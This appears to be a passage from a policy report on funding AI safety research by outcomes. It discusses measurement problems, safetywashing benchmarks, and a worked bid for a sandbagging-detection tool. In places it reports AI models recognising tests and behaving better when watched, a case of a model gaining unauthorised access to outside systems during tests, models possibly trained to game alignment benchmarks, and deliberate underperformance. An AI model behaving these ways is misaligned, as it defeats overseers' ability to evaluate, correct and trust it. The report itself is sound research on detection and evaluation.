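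Ordinary financial checks would not catch this. The Alignment Project requires a full audit trail for staff time, which can show that people worked on the project but not that the project was new. It also asks bidders to justify their need for financial help. This makes sense for a university, but a rich company can always say its safety budget is fully committed.

Substitution happens when a grant pays for a new project and the company spends less of its own money on other safety work. Suppose a developer planned to spend £50 million on safety and wins £2 million for a project it would not have funded itself. Its managers decide that £50 million in total is still enough, so they move £2 million of the company's own money to product development. The project passes any additionality test applied to individual projects, but total spending on safety has not risen.

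A fund could detect substitution only by looking at the company's whole safety effort, including staff and computing time. Even then, growth in the safety budget might hide it. If the budget rises from £50 million to £80 million, an outsider cannot tell that the company had planned to spend £82 million.

Substitution seems less likely at the top of a large developer, where £2 million is too little to change the annual budget. It is more plausible within a research team of fixed size. Economists have little direct evidence on safety investment, so they rely mostly on theoretical models of these effects.

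### When a subsidy makes customers spend less

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes another kind of substitution, in which the developer's customers cut their spending. In the paper's model, one developer sells access to an AI system to several competing businesses. The developer can pay for safety training that benefits all of them, and each business can add its own training.

Suppose each business wants a total safety level of *K*, and the developer's work provides *x*. If *x* is below *K*, the business adds the missing *K* − *x*. Otherwise it adds nothing. The total is therefore the larger of *K* and *x*.

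If *K* is 100 and the developer contributes 60, each business adds 40. If a grant raises the developer's contribution to 80, each business cuts its own to 20, and the total remains 100. The businesses save money, but the product is no safer. The grant increases safety only if it raises the developer's contribution above 100.

To raise the total amount of safety work in this model, subsidies have to go to the businesses while they are still paying for it, and to the developer once they have stopped. The businesses are more likely to stop when the developer has many customers, because the same training then serves all of them and earns the developer more in fees.

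The model also supports helping the developer. The developer bargains with each business separately and captures only part of what its safety work is worth to them, so it may invest less in safety than would be best even for the industry itself. The businesses would pay for more safety work if they could act together. A government could subsidise the developer and recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

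These results cover everyday failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. The businesses probably spend nothing on dangers that fall mainly on people who are not their customers, so they have no spending to cut. That is another reason to limit grants to research that customers would not pay for.

### When a subsidy changes the race

Helping one developer can also affect how its rivals behave. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that race to develop a powerful AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A disaster harms all of them.

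If a company spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *BX*ₚ^β and *s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ).

Here *s* is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive its spending is, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of work improves with more computing. θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it grows more capable.

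If a company doubles its computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 1/2, the odds fall by 29% if θ is 2 and rise by 19% if θ is 1/2. When the companies are identical, cheaper computing for all of them therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. Otherwise, a general subsidy does harm even though every company spends part of it on safety.

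Jensen and colleagues then looked at subsidising only one of two companies. They first defined the more careful company as the one that believes safety is more expensive to achieve. Subsidising that company often makes a disaster more likely when the two companies' beliefs differ only somewhat. It works better than subsidising the rival if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

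A similar result holds in a version of the model where the more careful company expects to lose more from a disaster. When that company gets cheaper computing, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful company's additional safety work may not make up for it. In some cases, subsidising the less careful company is safer, because that company is then under less pressure and the careful company does not sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

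A large enough subsidy for one company can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner has time to be careful. But the funder would then be choosing the winner of the race. The result also fails if companies value better performance for reasons other than winning, as they surely do when customers pay for it.

These findings come from numerical solutions for many chosen sets of values, not from general proofs. They also concern very large subsidies. In the main comparisons, the favoured company pays half as much for computing as its rival, a saving that would be worth about $400 billion on Anthropic's commitments. A £1 million grant would not change any company's position in the race.

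A grant for safety research is also narrower than cheap computing for any purpose, but this difference can disappear in practice. If a fund supplies computing time for safety work that the company would have done anyway, the company can use the computing time it saves to improve performance. The model is therefore a reason to avoid large awards of computing time to whichever leading developer a panel considers the most responsible.

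Subsidies did better in an earlier model by Han and colleagues (2021). According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, taxes on unsafe development and rewards for safe development both reduced risk under certain conditions, but only the taxes could hold back innovation too much. In that model, the government pays for safe conduct instead of making an input cheaper. This supports paying for outcomes if the government can tell safe conduct from unsafe conduct.

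### Bidders that need the money

Universities and small non-profits can show more easily than AI developers that a grant would make a difference, because they usually cannot pay for a large project themselves. The Alignment Project also offers them computing power that few academics could otherwise get. Many useful topics can be studied without the largest models, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that academia may be particularly well suited to interpretability for this reason.

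Academics can relabel work too, for instance by applying for money to finish a study that another grant has already paid for. They also have more sources of funding than they once did. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Resolution's grant alone is 13 times that total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that the funder is making faster decisions and bigger grants, and encouraging organisations to think about how they could spend more. A new public fund would have to check that it was not paying for work Coefficient Giving would have supported.

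Researchers may now be scarcer than money. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its founders include researchers from the AI Security Institute team that ran the Alignment Project. They were already working on alignment in government, so not all of Resolution's output can be credited to the grant. Funders that compete for the same few experts may mostly move them between organizations. Grants that train new researchers, or bring in mathematicians and computer scientists from other fields, would probably add more.

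The effect of a grant on a start-up is harder to judge. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* mentions support of between $100,000 and $2 million through the Alignment Project's partners. A young company with no cash might still get money from ordinary investors if customers want its product. Investors who take a stake will want a return, which pushes the company towards safety products that sell. Grants would add more by paying for work that investors consider too early or too hard to profit from.

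A small AI developer might be unable to pay for safety research itself, but helping it could reduce safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, when more capable systems are much harder to make safe, help that brings a weaker company closer to the leader can make both take less care over safety. A fund could reduce this risk by paying for specific safety work instead of subsidising the company's computing in general.

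### Research that needs a leading developer

Excluding the leading developers would also exclude some of the best-placed researchers. These companies know how they trained their models and often have new ones before outsiders can use them. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, university researchers studying an older model may miss it. Even with $160 million, Resolution hopes only to bring rigorous alignment research "closer to" an even footing with the leading companies. OpenAI says it supports outside researchers in approaches they can pursue outside those companies, which implies that there are others they cannot pursue there.

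This is a strong argument for involving developers, but not always for paying them. Researchers who need full access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can often use an open-weight model. Several topics in Open Philanthropy's call require this access, including finding hidden triggers for bad behaviour and making a model permanently forget dangerous information. When the research requires a developer's own model, a fund can pay an outside team and ask the developer to give the team access.

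Under that arrangement, the developer can refuse, delay or withdraw access, and researchers who depend on its goodwill may hesitate to publish damaging results. Some work also requires people who know the company's systems well. An outside team, for example, probably could not redesign how a developer trains its most advanced model, even with a large grant.

A sensible rule would open the main competition to universities, non-profits and small companies, and let leading developers bid only for work that outsiders cannot do. That work should have little commercial value, or the grant should pay for publication or access that the company has not already promised. Managers who know that a call for proposals is coming could easily reject a project just to make it eligible, so the fund should accept a rejection as evidence of need only if the company recorded it before the fund announced its plans.

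## Why safety results are harder to measure than development results

A fund that pays for outcomes needs to know how much the research reduced the risk of serious harm, and nobody can measure that directly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) calls a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. A laboratory can test a vaccine to establish which strains it covers, but an inspector can't establish that a model is safe by examining the model alone, because safety depends partly on how people deploy and use it.

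### Five points of comparison

Two impact bonds in development aid paid for gains in learning and household income, as measured by randomised trials. AI safety is far from this standard, which is the best practice in aid.

| | Learning or household income | Risk of serious AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone observe the outcome? | Yes, with tests and interviews | No, only signs that may be related to it |
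| How often does it occur? | Every pupil has a score and every household spends money | Seldom, and the worst harms have never occurred |
| Is there a comparison group? | Yes, villages without the programme | Sometimes for a model, but not for the world |
| How long does it take to appear? | Up to about three years | Possibly many years, in models that do not exist yet |
| Does the thing measured react to the test? | A little, through coaching or slanted answers | Yes, if the model recognises the test |

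IDinsight's staff could measure learning in Rajasthan by asking children to subtract one number from another. Safety research is supposed to make a harm less likely, and if the harm does not happen, an outside observer cannot tell whether the research prevented it or luck did.

AI research has only one measurement advantage over development aid, which is that comparison groups are easier to create. Researchers can copy a model exactly, train one copy with a new method, and give both copies the same tasks, while aid evaluators can't duplicate a village. But the experiment measures only what the method does to that model in those tasks. It can't show what would have happened without the grant, and the few leading developers follow each other's work too closely to serve as controls for one another.

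Some development outcomes are nearly as hard to measure as safety results. A donor that wants better local government has to wait years for it, has few comparable cases, and deals with officials who know what the inspectors will look for. A fund for safety research would have more in common with Ghana's district grants, where districts' scores had almost no relation to the quality of their public services, than with a programme that pays for reading results.

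### How many trials a rare failure takes

If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so zero failures in *n* representative trials show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if the model fails once.

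It takes far more trials to show that a project has improved matters. To compare failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at 5% significance with 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference), each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials. If a project halves the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, *n* is about 470,000. The evaluators would expect some 47 failures in one group and 24 in the other.

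| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to show a lower rate | Trials per group needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 47 million |

By the same standard, detecting a gain as large as the one Educate Girls produced (0.31 standard deviations) would require only about 160 pupils per group, or several times that once evaluators account for similarities among pupils at the same school.

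A large developer can run 470,000 trials, because each one is only a run of a computer program. Making the trials representative is much harder. Suppose evaluators write 300 situations and reword each one 100 times. If the results within a situation have a correlation of just 0.1, the 30,000 trials are worth roughly 2,750 independent ones, and a record with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 900. The trials also have to resemble the situations in which a model would do serious damage, and nobody has a list of those situations.

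If a contract paid only when a model completed 30,000 trials without a failure, developers would often go unpaid for good work. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half what the contract allowed, would pass only 22% of the time. Even a model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A developer could improve its chances by testing ten slightly different versions and reporting the best. If each version had a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, any one of them would have a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. The fund would therefore need to see every test the developer ran.

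Even these numbers are optimistic for a catastrophe, because evaluators can't run trials. If the risk is 1% a year and a project halves it, the chance of a year without a catastrophe rises from 99% to 99.5%. Showing that the risk was below 1% would take about 300 years without one. A fund would therefore have to measure lesser failures and assume that they are related to the serious ones.

### Benchmarks that rise with general ability

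A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It avoids the rare-event problem because models fail many of the tasks, but the score may rise for reasons that have little to do with safety.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often safety benchmarks simply track general ability. Ren and colleagues combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. They then ranked 26 chat models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. Capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

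| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| RMS calibration error | Matching stated confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
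| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help an attacker | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied tracked capability closely enough for a developer to present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They suggest that one cause is researchers describing their work as safety research to win grants.

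Suppose a fund had paid £100,000 for every point a developer gained on TruthfulQA. A larger model might have scored ten points higher with no safety work, and the developer would have collected £1 million. Sycophancy, by contrast, can get worse as models become more capable. A team that kept its models' sycophancy score steady as they improved would have achieved something, but a contract that paid only for a better score would have given it nothing.

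Sometimes a safety score improves with a model's accuracy because of how the score is calculated. Suppose one model says it is 90% sure of each answer and is right 90% of the time, while another says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts in which lower is better, combines calibration error with a second term, which here is the accuracy multiplied by the error rate. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

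These correlations are out of date, because the sample included models such as Llama-3 70B and developers have since changed how they train. The study also compared models from many companies, so it can't show that greater capability caused the higher scores, because more capable models may also have had more safety training. Ren and colleagues advised developers to repeat such checks as methods changed. A fund that relied on the 2024 figures would be using data about models that hardly anyone still runs.

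A benchmark can also pass this check and still mislead. WMDP, which tests knowledge that would help someone make weapons or mount cyberattacks, looked hard to safetywash because its safety scores got worse as models improved. Researchers use it to judge "unlearning", or training a model to forget dangerous material. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had supposedly forgotten the cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A fund that paid for unlearning as measured by WMDP might therefore have paid for hiding dangerous knowledge, which is worth much less if a user can recover it.

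Other tests stop being useful because models score too high for the tests to detect further gains in capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this had happened to Anthropic's clearest evaluations.

### When a model recognises the test

Good behaviour in trials is evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them when the models believe nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

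Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real tasks but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would misbehave in only one test in 100,000, so it would have a 74% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If it did, evaluators would report with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, although the rate in real use was 1 in 1,000. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

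Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested. This is becoming less reliable: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Evaluators can also look inside the model for activity linked to recognising a test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's study of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. But Lindsey considers the tools for reading this activity still too unreliable to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

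Paying for good behaviour on tests would make the problem worse, because it gives developers a reason to train models on similar tests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this may already have happened. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. As in Baker's model, a measure that tracked the goal may stop doing so once developers are paid for scoring well on it.

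### Incidents, attacks, adoption and forecasts

A fund could count real incidents instead of test failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the count depends on the search. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

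The first search implies one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the last search implies one per 120 million. A fund could not use either figure as a rate of misbehaviour, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an incident. If a fund paid developers for low counts, they would have a reason to search less. Anthropic searched more, and it looked worse because it found a fourth case.

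Incident counts also combine several causes. In all four cases, a partner had mistakenly connected the test to the internet, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three incidents Anthropic had found by then, and another that the AI Security Institute reported, to weak operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better network settings could prevent similar incidents without fixing either fault.

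Expert red-teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat a safeguard, makes failures common enough to study. It can also provide a clear target. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding ways around the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding such workarounds. Anthropic reported success in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bounties on biological weapons.

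That is a better measure than most, because outsiders with a reason to succeed set the standard. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran both searches and judged the result. The comparison also measures the quality of the search rather than the safeguard, which might be as easy to defeat as before. If a fund paid a developer when a red team failed to break its safeguard, the developer would want a weak team and a short deadline.

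Comparing the flaws found by two independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many both have missed. If one team finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, with four in common, the estimated total is 10 × 8/4 = 20. Together they have found 14, which leaves about six. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low.

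Adoption by other developers is harder to fake, since a rival has no reason to spend money on a useless method. But a rival may also adopt a method because it makes the product more attractive, as happened with human feedback. Useful work may also spread slowly. Cotra says researchers at AI companies study each other's published reports, but that these seldom contain enough detail to be as helpful as they could be. A fund that counted adopters would therefore be measuring how well a method was explained as well as how good it was. It would also have to rely on companies to report what they use internally.

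Forecasts of outcomes that nobody can observe yet can help a fund choose between proposals, but basing payment on them would amount to paying for experts' opinions. A fund might ask a panel how likely a disaster is with and without a project, and pay for the difference. Only one of the two forecasts could ever be tested, because the project either goes ahead or it doesn't. Even that test would reveal little about the forecasters' accuracy. If one puts the risk at 1% and another at 0.5%, a year without a disaster barely helps to show who is more accurate. Cotra adds that it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become far more capable.

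### Who gets the credit when risk is low

Developers also publish structured arguments that their models are safe enough, which outsiders can review. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Reviewers can weigh many kinds of evidence together, which no single score can do. A fund might therefore consider paying whenever a reviewer agrees that the risk is low.

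METR's experience is a warning against paying developers for a verdict of low risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A fund that paid for the verdict would have rewarded Anthropic mainly for its models' limited capabilities.

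A hypothetical example shows how badly such a payment could go wrong. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model with harmful aims (10% likely), enough capability to cause one (1%) and a failure of the safeguards (50%). If these are independent, the risk is 0.05%. A grant then pays for research that halves the chance that the safeguards fail. Meanwhile, the developer trains a new model, which has a 20% chance of being capable enough. If the chance of harmful aims is still 10%, the risk rises to 0.5%, even though the research made the safeguards more reliable.

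| | Old safeguards | Better safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| New model | 1% | 0.5% |

The research halved the risk from either model, but the risk a reviewer would see rose tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%. A fund that paid for low risk would have paid the developer before the research and refused afterwards. To credit the research properly, the reviewer would have to estimate the risk from the new model with the old safeguards, a combination that never existed.

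A favourable verdict can also rest on very thin evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on the model's limited capabilities. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed because of later evidence that the model could not do the work, but said that it would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone.

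Most of the tests of autonomy had saturated by then, and Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had said no, as many as 17% of similar staff might have said yes, at 95% confidence. METR again found the risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

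AI developers can also change their own safety thresholds. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for help with novel weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but if a fund had paid Anthropic to stay below the threshold, the payment would have depended on a definition Anthropic could change.

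Reviewers depend on the developer for access, which limits their independence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto their review, although it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reasonable concern creates a dilemma for a fund, because publishing the evidence for a safety result might itself cause a capability spillover.

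METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may have been necessary to secure the companies' cooperation, but a fund needs such comparisons to decide which bidder achieved more.

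### When the goal moves before the contract ends

Clist and Dercon warned that a results contract of under five years may be too short, but in AI safety a five-year contract may outlast its purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully in terms of their parts and how those parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model completely had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. The team also needed to investigate real misbehaviour and catch problems that no longer showed up in models' written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

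Suppose a fund had signed a five-year contract with such a team in 2024 to pay for each percentage point of a model's internal activity that the team could explain. By the end of 2026, the team would have had to choose between the money and the work it now considered most useful. If it stuck to the contract, the fund would have got the measured result it was paying for, but the research would have been less useful. If the fund agreed to change the target, it would have had to trust the team's reasons, because a team that had failed could offer the same explanation.

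This problem is milder in aid. Gains in reading and household income were still worth paying for when the two impact bonds ended, even though a pandemic had interrupted one of them. In research, finding out that a goal is impractical can be valuable, but a contract that pays only for reaching the goal pays nothing for that finding.

### What outsiders can check

Some products of safety research are much easier to verify, but they are all outputs in the results chain, so someone still has to argue that they reduce serious harm.

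Fixes to known faults are probably the easiest results to measure, because researchers can trigger the fault on demand. If a model gives in to a certain kind of attack in 20% of trials and the fix is meant to cut this to 10%, evaluators need only about 200 trials per group to detect the difference. They should use versions of the attack that the developer has not seen, since otherwise the developer could block the familiar wording and leave the weakness in place. A fault in the testing environment, such as an accidental internet connection, is even easier to check, because an inspector can test whether anything gets through.

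Other teams can also test a tool if they have the code and instructions. One good test is to plant hidden behaviours in several models and see whether auditors find more of them with the tool than without it. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons, the smallest working units of a network, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had modified. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparisons like these let a fund see whether a tool improves on existing ones. However, a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

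Mathematical proofs offer the firmest verification, provided that the donor and grantee agree beforehand on the exact statement to be proved. A computer can then check every step, so the donor doesn't need to trust the grantee or run thousands of trials. Choosing the statement is difficult. A proof that a program never sends data to an unapproved address doesn't protect the data if an attacker controls an approved address, and an expert has to notice that before anyone signs the contract.

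## How to design an outcome-based fund for AI safety research

A fund can pay for results that outsiders can check, such as a proof or a fix to a known fault. Much safety research produces nothing so easy to check, so a fund needs more than one way of paying. *Lessons of Challenge Funds for Resilience Building* (Yaron, Hepworth and Verkaart, 2019) found little robust evidence on what makes a good challenge fund, so any design has to rest mainly on avoiding earlier funds' mistakes.

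### Matching payment to what outsiders can check

Prizes and payments for results suit work that the fund and the bidder can specify in advance, such as a fix for a known fault, a proof of an agreed statement or a device that meets a technical standard.

Staged grants suit exploratory research. The fund pays a team's costs for six months or a year, and outside experts then decide whether to fund the next stage. They should judge what the team learned and how carefully it worked, so that a sound study of an idea that fails can still lead to more funding.

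When a team's job is to look for bad news, none of its payment should depend on the outcome, or it would have a reason to stop looking. This applies to counting incidents, testing another company's model and judging how dangerous a model is.

Baker's model, adjusted for risk, gives a rough guide to how much pay should depend on the measure. As before, *g* is what the measure rewards, *r*σ² reflects how much the grantee suffers from uncertainty, and only the first of two tasks has value.

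| Work | Measure *g* | *r*σ² | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification, large developer | (1, 0.2) | 0.3 | 75% |
| Fixed specification, small non-profit | (1, 0.2) | 2 | 33% |
| Exploratory research | (1, 3) | 2 | 8% |
| Looking for bad news | (0, 1) | Any | 0% |

The inputs are invented, and a rate in this model is not quite the same as a share of a grant, but the order should hold for any plausible numbers. A fund could round the shares to 70%, 30%, 10% and 0%. In exploratory research, the 10% should depend on delivering usable data, code and a full account of what went wrong, because tying it to a positive finding would encourage teams to produce one.

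### A £40 million fund

Suppose a donor provides £40 million over five years.

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Result payments and prizes | £10 million |
| Staged grants for exploratory research | £17 million |
| Grants that do not depend on outcomes | £4 million |
| Verification and audits | £5 million |
| Running the fund | £4 million |

Verification and management cost £9 million, or 29% of the £31 million available for research. Aid fund managers charged about as much for an involved service. Leading developers may receive at most £5 million in total, all of it from the money for results.

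Each of the fund's main rules responds to a problem that has already occurred elsewhere:

| Decision | Rule | Earlier problem |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Choose neglected topics every year, after asking developers in confidence what they already do | Companies published most on topics that also helped their products |
| Eligibility | Let leading developers bid only for work that outsiders cannot do and the law does not require | AECF supported multinationals with ready access to capital |
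| Forecasts | Discount every forecast before ranking the bids | Most sampled AECF projects fell far short of their forecasts |
| Additionality | Ask developers for a record that predates the fund | AECF and its evaluators could not settle what companies would have done |
| Measure | Agree on it before work starts, and pay on a sliding scale | Heinz managers shifted shipments to meet yearly targets |
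| Verification | Have the fund choose and pay the verifier | GAVI paid for vaccinations that governments' own records overstated |
| Payment | Hold some back until another team repeats the result | Zambian energy companies earned nothing more by repairing faulty connections |
| Publication | Pay in full only when others can use the result | Companies kept some safety research private |
| Spillovers | Test whether the method also makes models more capable | Human feedback made chatbots more useful as well as safer |

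The choice of problem matters most for prizes and result payments, because bidders will pursue the stated goal even if it is badly worded. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that briefly reviewed the case for a very large alignment prize in 2022, suggested three tests for a question. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept it, the people the funder hopes to attract should like it, and someone highly sceptical of such prizes should have tried to find its flaws. Near-consensus is a sensible standard before a fund commits millions to one specification, though it is too much to ask of exploratory work.

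The fund must also be free to leave money unspent, because bidders in Boleslavsky and colleagues' model worked less when they knew the funder had to give away its whole budget. The fund should set a minimum standard, reject every bid below it, and carry unspent money forward or return it. The donor should promise in writing not to treat an underspend as a failure by the fund manager.

### One bid, from application to final payment

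Suppose the fund's first call is for a tool that detects when models deliberately do badly on tests, which could hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. The fund's verifier will take 200 copies of open-weight models, train 100 of them to underperform and leave the other 100 unaltered. Existing tools catch about 50 of the 100 underperforming models. The fund will pay for each detection beyond that, up to a total of 80, as long as the tool wrongly flags no more than five of the unaltered models.

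A leading developer asks for £2 million towards a project that would cost it £4 million. The £4 million includes computing time, priced at what the company could have charged customers for it. Outsiders cannot do the work because it requires confidential training records from the company's newest model.

**Additionality.** The developer supplies the minutes of a budget meeting held eight months before the fund announced its plans. Managers had valued the project at £2.5 million and turned it down, so a grant would have to be worth at least £1.5 million to change their minds. The fund also asks whether the topic needs charitable funding. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research on risks from interacting AI systems, includes a similar criterion, which is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely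 to solve the problem. A topic can meet that criterion even if a particular company would have done the work anyway, so the fund needs both checks.

**The forecast.** The developer predicts that its tool will catch 85 models. The fund starts from the 50 that existing tools catch, and adds only the part of the promised improvement that its evidence supports:

adjusted forecast = 50 + *w* × (forecast − 50).

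Here *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the reliability of the forecast. The developer let the verifier test a prototype, so the fund sets *w* at 0.6, which adjusts the developer's forecast to 71. A rival predicts 95 but relies entirely on its own tests, so the fund sets *w* at 0.25, which lowers the rival's forecast to 61. The developer therefore wins despite its lower original forecast. Neither bidder gets credit for leverage.

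**The contract.** The developer will receive £600,000 for a working prototype and up to £1 million for the result. The last £400,000 is a holdback that depends on a second test a year later. If the tool catches 71 models in both tests, the developer will earn £1.58 million, just enough to make the project worthwhile.

| Month | Event | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The fund opens the call | – |
| 2 | The developer sends a two-page outline | – |
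| 5 | An independent panel ranks the full bids, and the fund signs the contract | – |
| 11 | The prototype works on 20 practice models, and auditors check the staff records | £600,000 |
| 23 | The finished tool catches 74 of the 100 underperforming models and wrongly flags four others | £800,000 |
| 35 | A university team runs the published tool on newer models and catches 68 of 100 | £240,000 |

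The developer earns 80% of the result payment because 74 is 80% of the way from 50 to 80. It later earns 60% of the holdback. In total, the developer receives £1.64 million and the fund keeps the other £360,000.

A sliding scale is fairer than a single target here. If the tool's true detection rate is 70%, a test on 100 models has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Under an all-or-nothing target of 70%, whether the developer received £1 million or nothing would depend on chance. On the sliding scale, an error of 4.6 points would change the result payment by about £150,000.

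**Undisclosed tests.** The developer gets practice models but never sees the test models. It sends its tool to the verifier, who runs it on them. The verifier trains the test models to underperform in several ways that the practice models do not, and retires them after one use. Before the work begins, the verifier also publishes a digital fingerprint of the test files, which does not reveal their contents but would show if anyone changed them later. These tests do not prove that the tool would catch a model that had learned to underperform without anyone intending it.

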